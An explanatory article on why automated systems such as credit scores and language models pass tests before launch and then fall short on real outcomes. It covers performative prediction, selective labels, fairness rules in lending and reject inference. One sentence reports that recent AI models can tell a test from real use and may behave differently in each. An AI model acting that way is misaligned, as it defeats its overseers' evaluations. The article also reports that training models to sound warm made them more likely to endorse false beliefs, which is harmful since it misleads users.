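# Why AI systems pass tests before launch and fail on outcomes after it

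## What a test before launch measures and what deployment records

Banks, employers, social media platforms and AI developers usually test an automated system before they use it on real cases. A *pre-deployment evaluation* is any measurement of a system at that stage, whether on stored records, on written test prompts or with recruited participants. *Outcome statistics* count what happened to real people or cases after launch, such as how many borrowers defaulted, how many applicants got an interview or how many people saw a hateful post. These statistics can be much worse than the evaluation implied. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review, calls this an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI. The same gap occurs in much simpler systems, such as credit scores.

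Sometimes a system's test results and its outcomes after launch differ simply because the test was bad or somebody counted wrongly. The difference is more puzzling when the test was competent and the count was correct. In those cases, both numbers are accurate, but they measure different things.

### How a standard test works

To build a predictive model such as a credit score, the developer takes past cases whose outcomes are known and splits them in two. The model learns from one part, the training set. The developer keeps the other part, the *held-out data*, for testing, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presenting *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

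The score comes from a *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Suppose the model predicts an 8% chance that a borrower will default. Under squared error, a common choice, the loss is (0 − 0.08)² = 0.0064 if the borrower repays and (1 − 0.08)² = 0.8464 if the borrower defaults. The developer averages the loss over all the held-out cases, and the model passes if the average is below a threshold, perhaps a fixed maximum or the score of the model already in use.

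The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, says that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". It mentions out-of-sample testing, which uses cases absent from training, and out-of-time testing, which uses cases from a different period. Out-of-time testing can reveal that a pattern was already fading, but it can't show what effects the new model's own decisions will have, because all the test records date from before its launch. The regulators also describe continuing to check a model after it passes, by comparing its outputs with real outcomes and watching for changes in products, clients and markets. Their guidance is advisory and excludes generative AI, which they consider too new and fast-moving.

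Language models mostly face a different test, the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks meant to represent real use. The score is typically the share of answers that a grader accepts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The agency's statisticians analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found more uncertainty about generalised accuracy than about benchmark accuracy. On one of the benchmarks, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

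Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and users may ask other kinds. Bengio and colleagues add that recent models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

### How an outcome statistic comes about

To calculate a default rate, someone has to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default, which loans to include in the denominator, and how long to wait, since a loan made last month has had little time to default. The lender also sees repayment only from people it approved, a problem known as *selective labels*.

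*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, gives several reasons why plentiful deployment data may not support a claim about a system. The counted event may not represent the ability in question. The conditions of use may differ from those the claim covers, or the way the data arose may introduce uncontrolled differences. There may also be no definition of exposure, the number of opportunities the event had to occur. Exposure is the easiest of these to get wrong. For example, if a chatbot's users double, its harmful replies will roughly double too, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

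Outcomes are harder to interpret when people act on the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients likely to return soon after discharge. If staff arrange follow-up care for a flagged patient and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's statistics, even though the patient might have returned without the extra care. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts death. Doctors who see a high predicted risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the model appears accurate. A model's quality therefore can't be judged only by whether outcomes match its test results.

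### The distribution map and performative risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a notation for this. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it predicts. Write z = (x, y) for a case, where x holds the known features (income, payment history) and y the outcome (default or not). The loss of the model on that case is ℓ(z; θ). A *distribution* gives the probability of each possible kind of case. An ordinary test assumes one fixed distribution, which Perdomo and colleagues write as plain D and which can take the label D₀ to mark it as the world before launch. The average loss on held-out data is an estimate of

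$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D_0}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

the expected loss of model θ on cases from D₀.

Deployment brings in a second object. The *distribution map* D(·) takes a model's parameters and returns a distribution: D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results when people make decisions with model θ. A different model may bring about a different mix. The *performative risk* of θ is its expected loss on the distribution that it brings about itself:

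$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The parameters now appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the distribution of cases the model faces after deployment. A million more held-out cases from D₀ would give a very precise estimate of the first expectation, but the performative risk would remain as unknown as before.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the performative risk into two parts. With Risk(θ, D) as shorthand for the expected loss of θ on D,

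$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D_0) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D_0)\big].$$

The test estimates the first term. The bracketed term is the change in loss that deployment causes, and it can be negative, since a model can also push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The paper rightly calls the equation a tautology, but it is useful for separating the loss measured by the test from the change caused by deployment. In the paper's version, some earlier model generated the starting distribution. That fits lending well, where the old records are the product of an old lending rule.

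The formalism covers only shifts that the model's deployment causes, and it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it cannot represent a recession. A default rate is also the average of y rather than a loss, so a lender can have very accurate predictions and a very high default rate. The same comparison still applies to default rates, because the old rate averages y over D₀ and the new one averages it over D(θ).

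### An invented loan example

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that sees a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They give no numbers, so the following figures are invented.

A lender trains a model to predict defaults, using records of loans at 10% interest. The model predicts that 8% of a certain group of borrowers will default, and it passes the test because 8% of that group default in the held-out data. The lender considers 8% risky, so it charges the next 1,000 such borrowers 18% interest, and 120 of them (12%) default. The model's prediction was correct for loans at 10% interest, but the new records measure defaults at 18% interest, which the test didn't cover.

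In squared error, the expected loss was 0.0736 on D₀ and is 0.1072 on D(θ), so the bracket in the equation equals 0.0336. Suppose the lender now retrains the model and it predicts 12%. If the interest rate stays at 18%, the loss falls only to 0.1056. Most of the increase came from the extra defaults themselves, because a 12% risk leaves more uncertainty about each borrower than an 8% risk does. Retraining corrects the forecast and prevents none of the 40 additional defaults. (Whether repeated retraining settles down at all is a separate mathematical question.)

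The default rate could also reach the same 12% without any borrower's risk changing. Suppose the 1,000 applicants were 400 people with a 2% risk of default and 600 with a 12% risk. At 10% interest everybody borrows, and 80 people default, 8 from the first group and 72 from the second. At 18% the safer 400 find a better offer elsewhere, and 72 of the remaining 600 default, which is 12%. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market built around this kind of selection. A lender could not distinguish the two cases from the default rate alone, but could do so from the number of people who accepted the loan.

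The direct effect of interest rates and the loss of customers require different remedies. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a bank could account for the direct effect by making its predictions depend on the interest rate. This works if the bank's records contain enough variation in rates to learn from. To account for departing customers, the bank would also need to know who leaves at each rate.

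In real experiments, higher interest rates also increased losses or defaults, but by less than in the example. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied a Chinese online lender that in early 2018 randomly offered about 11,000 approved applicants either its standard terms or borrowing costs roughly 40% lower. They estimated that a rate 10 percentage points higher cut acceptance by about 4.3 points and raised charge-offs, the debt a lender writes off, by about 1 point. The experiment does not show how much of the increase in charge-offs came from safer applicants declining the loans and how much from higher rates causing borrowers to default. In a nationwide randomised trial of a Mexican credit card, Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit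 Cards*, found that cutting interest by 30 points lowered default over 26 months by 2.5 points, from 19%, with no effect on the newest borrowers. Scaled to an eight-point rate increase, either effect would be less than one point, compared with four for the invented lender.

### Four mechanisms

The distribution map is silent about *why* the cases change. Four mechanisms account for many of the gaps between tests and outcomes.

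In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions change the people, data or signals it later works from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan et al., 2023) gives the example of a prediction system that repeatedly sends police to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of the actual crime rate there.

The people or things the system judges after launch are a *changed pool* if they differ from those in the test. The 600 borrowers who stayed at 18% are an example.

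*User adaptation* is when people change their behaviour because of the system or similar tools. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants who learn that their score depends on payment patterns may change those patterns to improve it.

*Compounding* is the build-up of small errors or disparities over several decisions, stages, turns or agents. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

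These mechanisms overlap. In the loan example, the changed pool becomes a feedback loop once the lender retrains on the 600. A pool can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the lender starting to advertise in another city. Compounding, unlike the others, can occur without any shift in the cases, because the test scored single steps and the outcome statistic counts whole chains. The mechanisms don't always do harm. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can entrench, strengthen or reduce a bias.

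### Rival explanations

A bad figure after launch does not establish that any of these mechanisms was at work. Each case needs checking against five other explanations.

*Outside drift* occurs when the cases change for reasons other than the system itself. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital's ageing population. In lending, the obvious example is unemployment, which can outweigh every other factor. In the Mexican trial, losing a job had seven times the effect on default of the 30-point change in interest. The best check is a comparison group from the same period that the system did not affect, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate outside drift from the system's own effects.

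Sampling noise also affects the results. If the true default rate is 8% and defaults are independent, a batch of 100 loans will show 12 or more defaults about one time in ten. A batch of 1,000 would almost never show 120 or more. Confidence intervals of the sort NIST recommends account for this noise, but they assume a fixed population of questions or cases, so they do not allow for a population that is about to change.

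A developer may also have picked the best of many models on one test set, which can inflate the chosen model's score. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the top score would average about 82.4%, with the extra 2.4 points due to luck. Models tested on the same cases tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation should be smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set and a separate, unused set decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which is a reason to consider other explanations first, at least when the gap between test and deployment results is large.

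*Test items seen in training* are a more serious worry for language models, because their training text can include published benchmark questions and answers. When it does, the score partly reflects memory. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency responded in July 2026 by launching a programme to test models on datasets their developers cannot see. A sharp drop in score on these unseen questions would point to leaked items, even if users and the world had not changed.

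Finally, the *product may have changed between test and launch*. If a developer adjusts a cut-off, rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions or adds a feature, the system in use is no longer the θ that was tested. Rerunning the original test may not reveal the difference. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

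## Equal-approval lending rules and what later happens to borrowers

Before launch, a lender can test a model for fairness as well as accuracy. The simplest fairness criterion, *demographic parity*, requires the same approval rate in each group, such as 60% in both. Another criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. People usually propose these criteria to help a group that has had too little credit. But a loan that ends in default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have, and neither criterion measures what happens to borrowers after the decision.

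In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues showed that a lending rule can satisfy either criterion and still harm the group it was supposed to help. Their evidence is a mathematical model and a simulation. The later studies that extend or dispute this result also use models and simulations, some with real credit or employment records. None of them tracked what happened to borrowers after a lender introduced an equal-approval rule.

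### The one-step model

Liu and colleagues consider two groups, A and B, of which A is disadvantaged. Each person has a credit score x. Write π(x) for the share of a group that has score x, ρ(x) for the probability that someone with that score repays, and τ(x) for the share of applicants at that score whom the bank approves. On each loan the bank expects to gain

$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

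where u₊ is its profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is its loss on a default. The loan also moves the borrower's score, by an expected

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

where c₊ is the rise after repayment and c₋ the drop after default. The model leaves the scores of refused applicants where they were. The change in a group's mean score is therefore

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

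The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero, and declines if it is negative. The paper calls this decline active harm.

The formulas for the bank's expected profit (u) and the borrower's expected change in credit score (Δ) have the same form but different constants, so they reach zero at different repayment probabilities. A bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even when the probability of repayment is 80%. A borrower who gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting breaks even at about 67%. Loans to people between 67% and 80% would raise their scores on average, but the bank refuses to make them because it would lose money. Below 67%, loans lose the bank money and lower borrowers' scores on average.

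Liu and colleagues assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher credit score, because a default costs the bank the money it lent while a repaid loan earns it only interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score. But it may well lend too little, in which case a fairness rule could help.

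How much an equal-approval rule helps a group depends on the group's *outcome curve*, which plots the change in its mean score (Δμ) against the share of the group that the bank approves, starting with the highest scores. The curve starts at zero and rises as long as each extra borrower is expected to gain points on average. It then falls and crosses zero at the *harm threshold*. A profit-maximising bank stops before the peak, and an equal-approval rule usually makes it approve more of the group. A small increase in approvals brings the group closer to the peak, but a larger one can leave it worse off than it would have been with no rule, and approvals beyond the harm threshold lower its mean score.

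### An invented example

Suppose group A has 100 people, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.5. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change is +52.5 points for each of the 20 and −37.5 for each of the 80. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so without an equal-approval rule it lends only to the 20.

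| People approved in group A | Expected defaults | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 48 | 16 | 0 |
| 60 | 22 | −4.5 |

Group B has 400 people, and 240 of them (60%) each repay with probability 0.9. The bank approves those 240. A regulator then requires equal approval rates. The bank could lower group B's rate to 20%, giving up 160 good loans and 80 units of profit, or raise group A's rate from 20% to 60%, making 40 bad loans with an expected loss of 60 units. It raises group A's rate, which reduces the gap measured by the fairness test to zero.

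In the later records, 22 of the 60 borrowers in group A default (37%), compared with 10% of borrowers in group B. Group A's mean score falls by 4.5 points, while group B's rises by 31.5.

If group A made up more than a quarter of all applicants, the bank would lose less money by cutting lending to group B than by lending more to group A, so group A would get no additional loans. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, equal approval pushes the bank past the harm threshold when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

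The example also depends on the 80 people being poor risks. If they repaid with probability 0.7, each loan to them would add 7.5 points on average, and approving 60 people would raise the group's mean by 13.5, more than the 10.5 it gains without the rule. The approval rates would be the same in both cases, so the fairness test would give the same result whether the rule helped the group or harmed it.

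### The simulation on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. The simulation compared white and Black borrowers, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population. It raised a borrower's score by 75 points for repayment and lowered it by 150 for default.

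When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, no rule lowered a group's mean score. A bank facing such large losses approves fewer people in every group, so equalising approval rates across groups takes less extra lending.

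The paper proves that equal opportunity can also overshoot the harm threshold, and that it can even make the bank lend *less* to the disadvantaged group than an unconstrained bank would. In some populations demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, while in others the reverse is true. If errors in the scores lead the bank to systematically underestimate group A, it lends too little to begin with, and both criteria are more likely to help.

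Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approvals that raise group A's mean score the most within a fixed limit on lost profit. This requires a good estimate of Δ(x), which their own simulation lacks. The score distributions and repayment rates came from data, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions, applied almost uniformly to everybody. The repayment rates also describe how people handled any of their accounts, which may differ from how a newly approved borrower would handle one more loan. The simulation shows that harm is possible at plausible settings, but gives little idea of how common it would be.

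### When lending more also pays the lender

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, using similar dynamics and the same credit data. They imagine a lender that weighs its own losses against unfairness, using a weight λ between 0 (ignore fairness) and 1 (ignore losses). On stored data, each increase in λ raises the lender's losses. They then score each rule on the population it produces, as in performative risk, and ask whether a fairer rule can be no worse for either side and better for at least one.

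A lender can profit from approving an applicant even when it expects to make nothing on her first loan. Suppose it earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, and the applicant's repayment probability is 83.3%, where it breaks even. If she repays and her probability rises to 90%, her next loan has an expected profit of 0.4. If she defaults, the lender turns her down next time and loses nothing further. Approving her therefore adds about 0.33 in expected future profit compared with refusing her. A test on past data misses this gain because it counts only the first loan.

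The theorem has two conditions. First, accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point must, on average, leave that person in a state that costs the lender less than a refusal would. If refused applicants cost the lender nothing, this is true whenever repayment improves a borrower's prospects. Second, fairness must be *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls, which here means reducing the burden on whichever group is worse off without approving fewer people in any group. When both conditions hold, any weight on fairness below some positive level is a mistake, because a fairer rule would have done better after launch.

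An *egalitarian* rule tries to close the gap between groups, which it can also do by refusing more applicants from the advantaged group. For such a rule, the theorem also requires that the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group exceed its loss on the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

In simulations with 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 data, Valdrighi and colleagues kept the penalty for default at 150 points and varied the reward for repayment. With Rawlsian fairness, weights were too small if they were below about 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points, 0.19 when it added 75 and 0.27 when it added 150. At those weights, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 620, 580 and 550 respectively, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. With egalitarian fairness and a 75-point reward, the lender did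 best by ignoring fairness, because white applicants were 88% of the population and the rule turned away profitable ones.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. In both papers, some extra lending just below the lender's break-even point can raise borrowers' scores. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, which counts one round of loans, this lending always loses the bank money. Valdrighi and colleagues find that the lender can also gain when the same people apply again. Liu and colleagues also show what happens to borrowers when a rule forces the lender to lend well below its break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues use different measures, the lender's losses and each group's refusal rate, and either can improve while a group's mean score falls.

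These simulations also differ by taking 50 points off the score of every applicant the lender refused, whereas Liu and colleagues took off none. The penalty doesn't change the lender's gain, since refused applicants stay refused, but it can change which rule is better for borrowers. With the penalty in the invented example, approving 20 people would lower group A's mean score by 29.5 points and approving 60 would lower it by 24.5, so equal approval becomes the better rule. A 50-point penalty seems large. Liu and colleagues note that a refusal can lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default.

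The lender's gain also calls for caution because it depends on the borrower coming back. A customer whose score has risen may take the next loan from a competitor, and the lender that took the first risk would then earn nothing from that loan.

A lender that monitors only accuracy after launch can mistake its borrowers' decline for success. In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues let scores fall after defaults but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's measured accuracy still improved, because an accuracy score penalises refusing people who would have repaid, and refusing borrowers counted as correct once they had defaulted and become less likely to repay. The improvement vanished when the simulation measured the lender's results only on the loans it made.

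### Longer simulations

Both papers cover only one round of lending, but real lenders keep making decisions about people whose scores reflect earlier ones. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* is software for simulating such repeated decisions. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) to study toy systems, including a lender, and found that analysing a rule at a single moment can miss unfairness that develops over time.

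In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) simulated the lending case under 768 combinations of settings. They varied whether the bank maximised profit or equalised opportunity, how much a default cost it, and how much repayments and defaults changed borrowers' scores. Borrowers gained 8 to 20 points for a repayment and lost 16 to 40 for a default, much smaller changes than in the one-step model. Because each combination could unfold in many ways, they ran it repeatedly, for 6,844 runs in all.

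The main measure was the gap between the approval rates of white and Black applicants. Averaged over all runs, it was 3.2% larger at the end than at the start. The average increase was more than 5% in about 45% of the combinations and at least 10% in about 17%. The choice of lending rule explained roughly 77% of the variation between combinations, far more than any assumption about how scores move. The gap grew less when the bank maximised profit than when it equalised opportunity, and it also grew less when the bank lost more on defaults.

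She and colleagues rightly say that this result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, but the two results are not independent. The later study used the same credit data and took its assumptions about borrowers from Liu and colleagues and from D'Amour and colleagues. Its measure also makes the profit-maximising bank look better, because it records how much the gap grew. A rule that keeps a wide gap constant scores better than one that lets a narrow gap widen a little. The measure is therefore reasonable for finding rules whose results worsen after launch, but poor for choosing the fairest rule.

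She and her colleagues did not check the simulation against real lenders. They knew of no suitable data, and thought it would be ethically questionable to collect some by deploying every version of a system on real people.

### Why equal error rates drift apart

A fairness measure can also change when the applicants, and how each would respond to any given decision, stay the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) traces this to how lenders and others measure errors. A lender's correct predictions can count as errors after staff act on them, just as the hospital warnings look like false alarms once follow-up care has worked.

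Suppose a lender's model flags existing borrowers who may default. Groups A and B each have 100 borrowers, 20 of whom would default if the lender did nothing. In each group, the model flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 who would repay. It misses 20% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of repayers in both groups, so it satisfies *equalised odds*, which requires error rates to be the same across groups.

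After launch, staff offer the flagged borrowers in group A an easier payment plan, and 8 of the 16 flagged borrowers who would otherwise have defaulted repay. Group A now has 12 observed defaults, of which the model missed 4, so its miss rate is 33%. It also has 88 repayers, of whom the model flagged 16, so its false alarm rate is 18%. Group B's miss rate is still 20%, and its false alarm rate is still 10%. An auditor would find that the model had become less accurate and less fair for group A. Yet the model flagged the same people as before, and the only change in group A was that 8 members avoided default.

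Mishler and Dalmasso put this in general terms. Let D be the decision (1 for the payment plan, 0 for none), and let Y⁰ and Y¹ be the outcomes a person would have without and with it. The observed outcome is

$$Y = (1-D)\,Y^{0} + D\,Y^{1}.$$

Y can change even if everyone's Y⁰ and Y¹ stay the same, because the model can change who gets D = 1. If it does so differently in the two groups, error rates that were equal in testing will generally diverge, and they can diverge further the more influence the model has on decisions. Demographic parity is unaffected because the share of each group that the model flags doesn't depend on outcomes.

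The proposed remedy is to define errors by a *counterfactual* outcome, usually Y⁰, what would have happened without the intervention. In each group in the example, 20 people would have defaulted without the plan and the model flags 16 of them, so the counterfactual error rates stay equal. This seems the right measure for a model meant to find people who need help.

Nobody observes Y⁰, the outcome without the plan, for a borrower who received the plan. The lender has to estimate it from similar borrowers who did not, and the estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, or if the lender assigned some plans at random. Counterfactual error rates also describe only the model's predictions, so a lender could keep them equal while its decisions widened the gap in defaults between the groups.

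### Forecasting the outcome itself

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, argue that a pre-deployment evaluation should forecast that gap. Their example is public employment services, which in several countries use models to predict who will stay out of work for a long time, and use those predictions to help decide who gets support. They ask how such a policy would change the rates of long-term unemployment among women and men.

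Let A be a person's gender, X the other recorded features, D the programme the person enters (or none), and Y whether the person becomes long-term unemployed. The forecast needs five assumptions:

1. *Consistency*: the outcome observed for a person who enters a programme is the outcome that programme would produce for that person.
2. *Unconfoundedness*: the recorded features include every common cause of the programme decision and the outcome.
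3. *No unprecedented decisions*: the new policy sends nobody to a programme that people with the same recorded features never entered before.
4. *Stable effects*: each programme works as well as it used to for people with given features.
5. *No feedback*: the newly unemployed have the same mix of features after launch as before.

Given these, the share of group a with outcome y after launch is

$$P_{\text{post}}(y \mid a) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid a,x,d)\; P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid a)\; P_{\text{post}}(d \mid a,x).$$

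Old records show how many people of each kind there are and how they fared in each programme. The last factor is the proposed policy, which the agency can write down before launch. Suppose people with certain features have a 50% rate of long-term unemployment without training and 38% with it. If the old policy trained 10% of them and the new one would train 60%, their forecast rate falls from 48.8% to 42.8%. The formula adds up these forecasts over everyone in the group.

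Zezulka and Genin used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate policies for 32,148 unemployed people. Long-term unemployment was 43.6% among women and 39.7% among men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. They estimated that vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes slightly raised it. They then ranked people by predicted risk and, in that order, gave each person the most effective programme that still had room.

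| Places available | Constraint on the risk scores | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Both sexes do better in every row, but with the number of places unchanged, the "fair" scores leave a slightly wider gap between men and women than before. Demographic parity also gave wider gaps than unconstrained scores. The women in the data were at higher risk, and a constraint that makes their scores resemble men's understates that risk, so fewer women get a place in the programmes that work.

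Flanders gives priority to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, while an Austrian proposal concentrated support on people at medium risk, on the theory that those at highest risk could not be helped. In the simulation, both approaches produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment, 38.6% with as many programme places as in 2003, but the Austrian one left a slightly wider gender gap. Choosing the right programme for each person mattered more, lowering the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points compared with random assignment, or 3.7 points with five times as many places.

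The rows with five times as many places are less reliable than the others because they assume that training would remain just as effective if far more people had it. Part of the benefit may come from trained people getting jobs that untrained applicants would otherwise have gotten. Unconfoundedness is also a strong assumption, but the Swiss records make it more believable than usual because they include caseworkers' assessments of their clients.

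A lender using the formula would have trouble with two of its assumptions. "No feedback" rules out the changes in credit scores that Liu and colleagues set out to study, so the forecast could cover only a first round of loans. "No unprecedented decisions" fails wherever the old rule refused everybody. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a score below 600 has no repayment records for those people, which is the problem of selective labels, and under an equal-approval rule that lowers the cut-off to 550 it would lend to some of them. Zezulka and Genin recommend building some randomisation into a policy so that its effects can be evaluated afterwards. For a lender, that would mean approving at random some applicants whom its model would refuse.

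## Two online lenders: Monedo's random approvals and Upstart's monitored model

Monedo, a German online lender formerly called Kreditech, made small loans to customers in Spain. It approved 1,967 applications without scoring them, so it lent to some people its model would normally refuse. Most lenders have no such records, so they cannot measure how much error comes from testing a model only on approved borrowers. Like most lenders, Upstart, an American lending platform, learns only from loans that its own model approved. For about three years, an independent monitor examined whom that model was turning away.

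### Who is missing from the test

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used Monedo's loans to measure how much selective labels distort a credit test. Several of the researchers worked for Monedo. Both papers counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind.

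| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused after scoring | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

With almost 2,000 loans, sampling noise would move the 66% by only about two points either way. Monedo historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the people it would have approved went bad at the usual 39%, then 73–84% of those it would have refused must have gone bad. The old model was clearly useful, but a test on approved borrowers leaves out most of the bad risks a new model has to identify.

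Suppose four people apply for loans. Two would repay, and the model puts their risk of default at 10% and 30%. The other two would default, and the model puts their risk at 20% and 90%. If the lender refuses the person at 90%, only one in three of the remaining people would default, compared with half of all applicants, so lending looks safer than it is.

The model's ability to rank people now looks worse, however. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer:

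$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s_{\text{default}} > s_{\text{repay}}\big).$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four applicants form four pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and the defaulter has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Without the person at 90%, it falls to 0.5 because the easiest case is gone.

Both effects appear in Monedo's data. In the 2019 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues found that among the 30% of people a model ranked as safest, about 84% repaid in the test on approved borrowers, but only 79% in the random sample. The AUC, however, was lower among approved borrowers (0.73) than in the random sample (0.80). A test on approved borrowers therefore makes a model look better on the measure that matters most to a lender, the share of its loans that go bad, but worse on AUC.

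The distortion affected some models more than others, so a lender could not rely on the test to pick the best one. When the researchers compared versions of a model with different settings, the rank correlation between AUC on approved borrowers and AUC in the random sample was 0.01, which means that choosing the version with the best test score was about as good as choosing blindly. Adding every refused applicant to the training data as a defaulter raised the AUC on approved borrowers from 0.730 to 0.733 but cut the AUC in the random sample from 0.80 to 0.68.

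### How large the error can get

For the 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that starts with a simple rule for approving applicants. The lender approves some applicants, sees who repays and retrains its model on the approved loans, then repeats these steps 500 times. They measured the bad rate among the applicants the model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

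The test on approved loans put this rate at about 14 bad loans per 1,000. Among new applicants it was about 210 per 1,000. The simulation drew every batch of applicants from the same distribution, so neither a recession nor any reaction to the model can explain the difference. Part of it comes from testing on people who had already passed one screening, because the safest 30% of them are a much more select group than the safest 30% of all applicants.

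The error on Monedo's real loans was far smaller, about 3.6 percentage points on the same measure. One likely reason is that Monedo's approved loans included many bad ones, so the test data contained the kind of borrower the model needed to recognise. The simulated figure is better read as an example of the error strict screening can hide than as a typical error.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

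Two remedies make use of the applications that a lender refused. *Reject inference* guesses how some refused applicants would have repaid and adds them to the training data. *Bayesian evaluation*, which Kozodoi and colleagues propose for testing, guesses their outcomes many times over and averages the results. It works as follows:

1. Assemble a test set of approved and refused applications from the same period, in the same proportions as among real applicants.
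2. Give each refused applicant a *prior*, a probability of default estimated beforehand. The score that the lender used when it refused the person will do.
3. Draw an outcome at random for each refused applicant. Someone with a prior of 70% becomes a defaulter in about 70% of draws.
4. Calculate the new model's AUC, bad rate or other measure on the whole set, using real outcomes for approved applicants and drawn ones for the rest.
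5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and stop when the running average barely changes.

If M is the chosen measure, f the new model and H_j the test set with the j-th draw of outcomes, the estimate after J draws is

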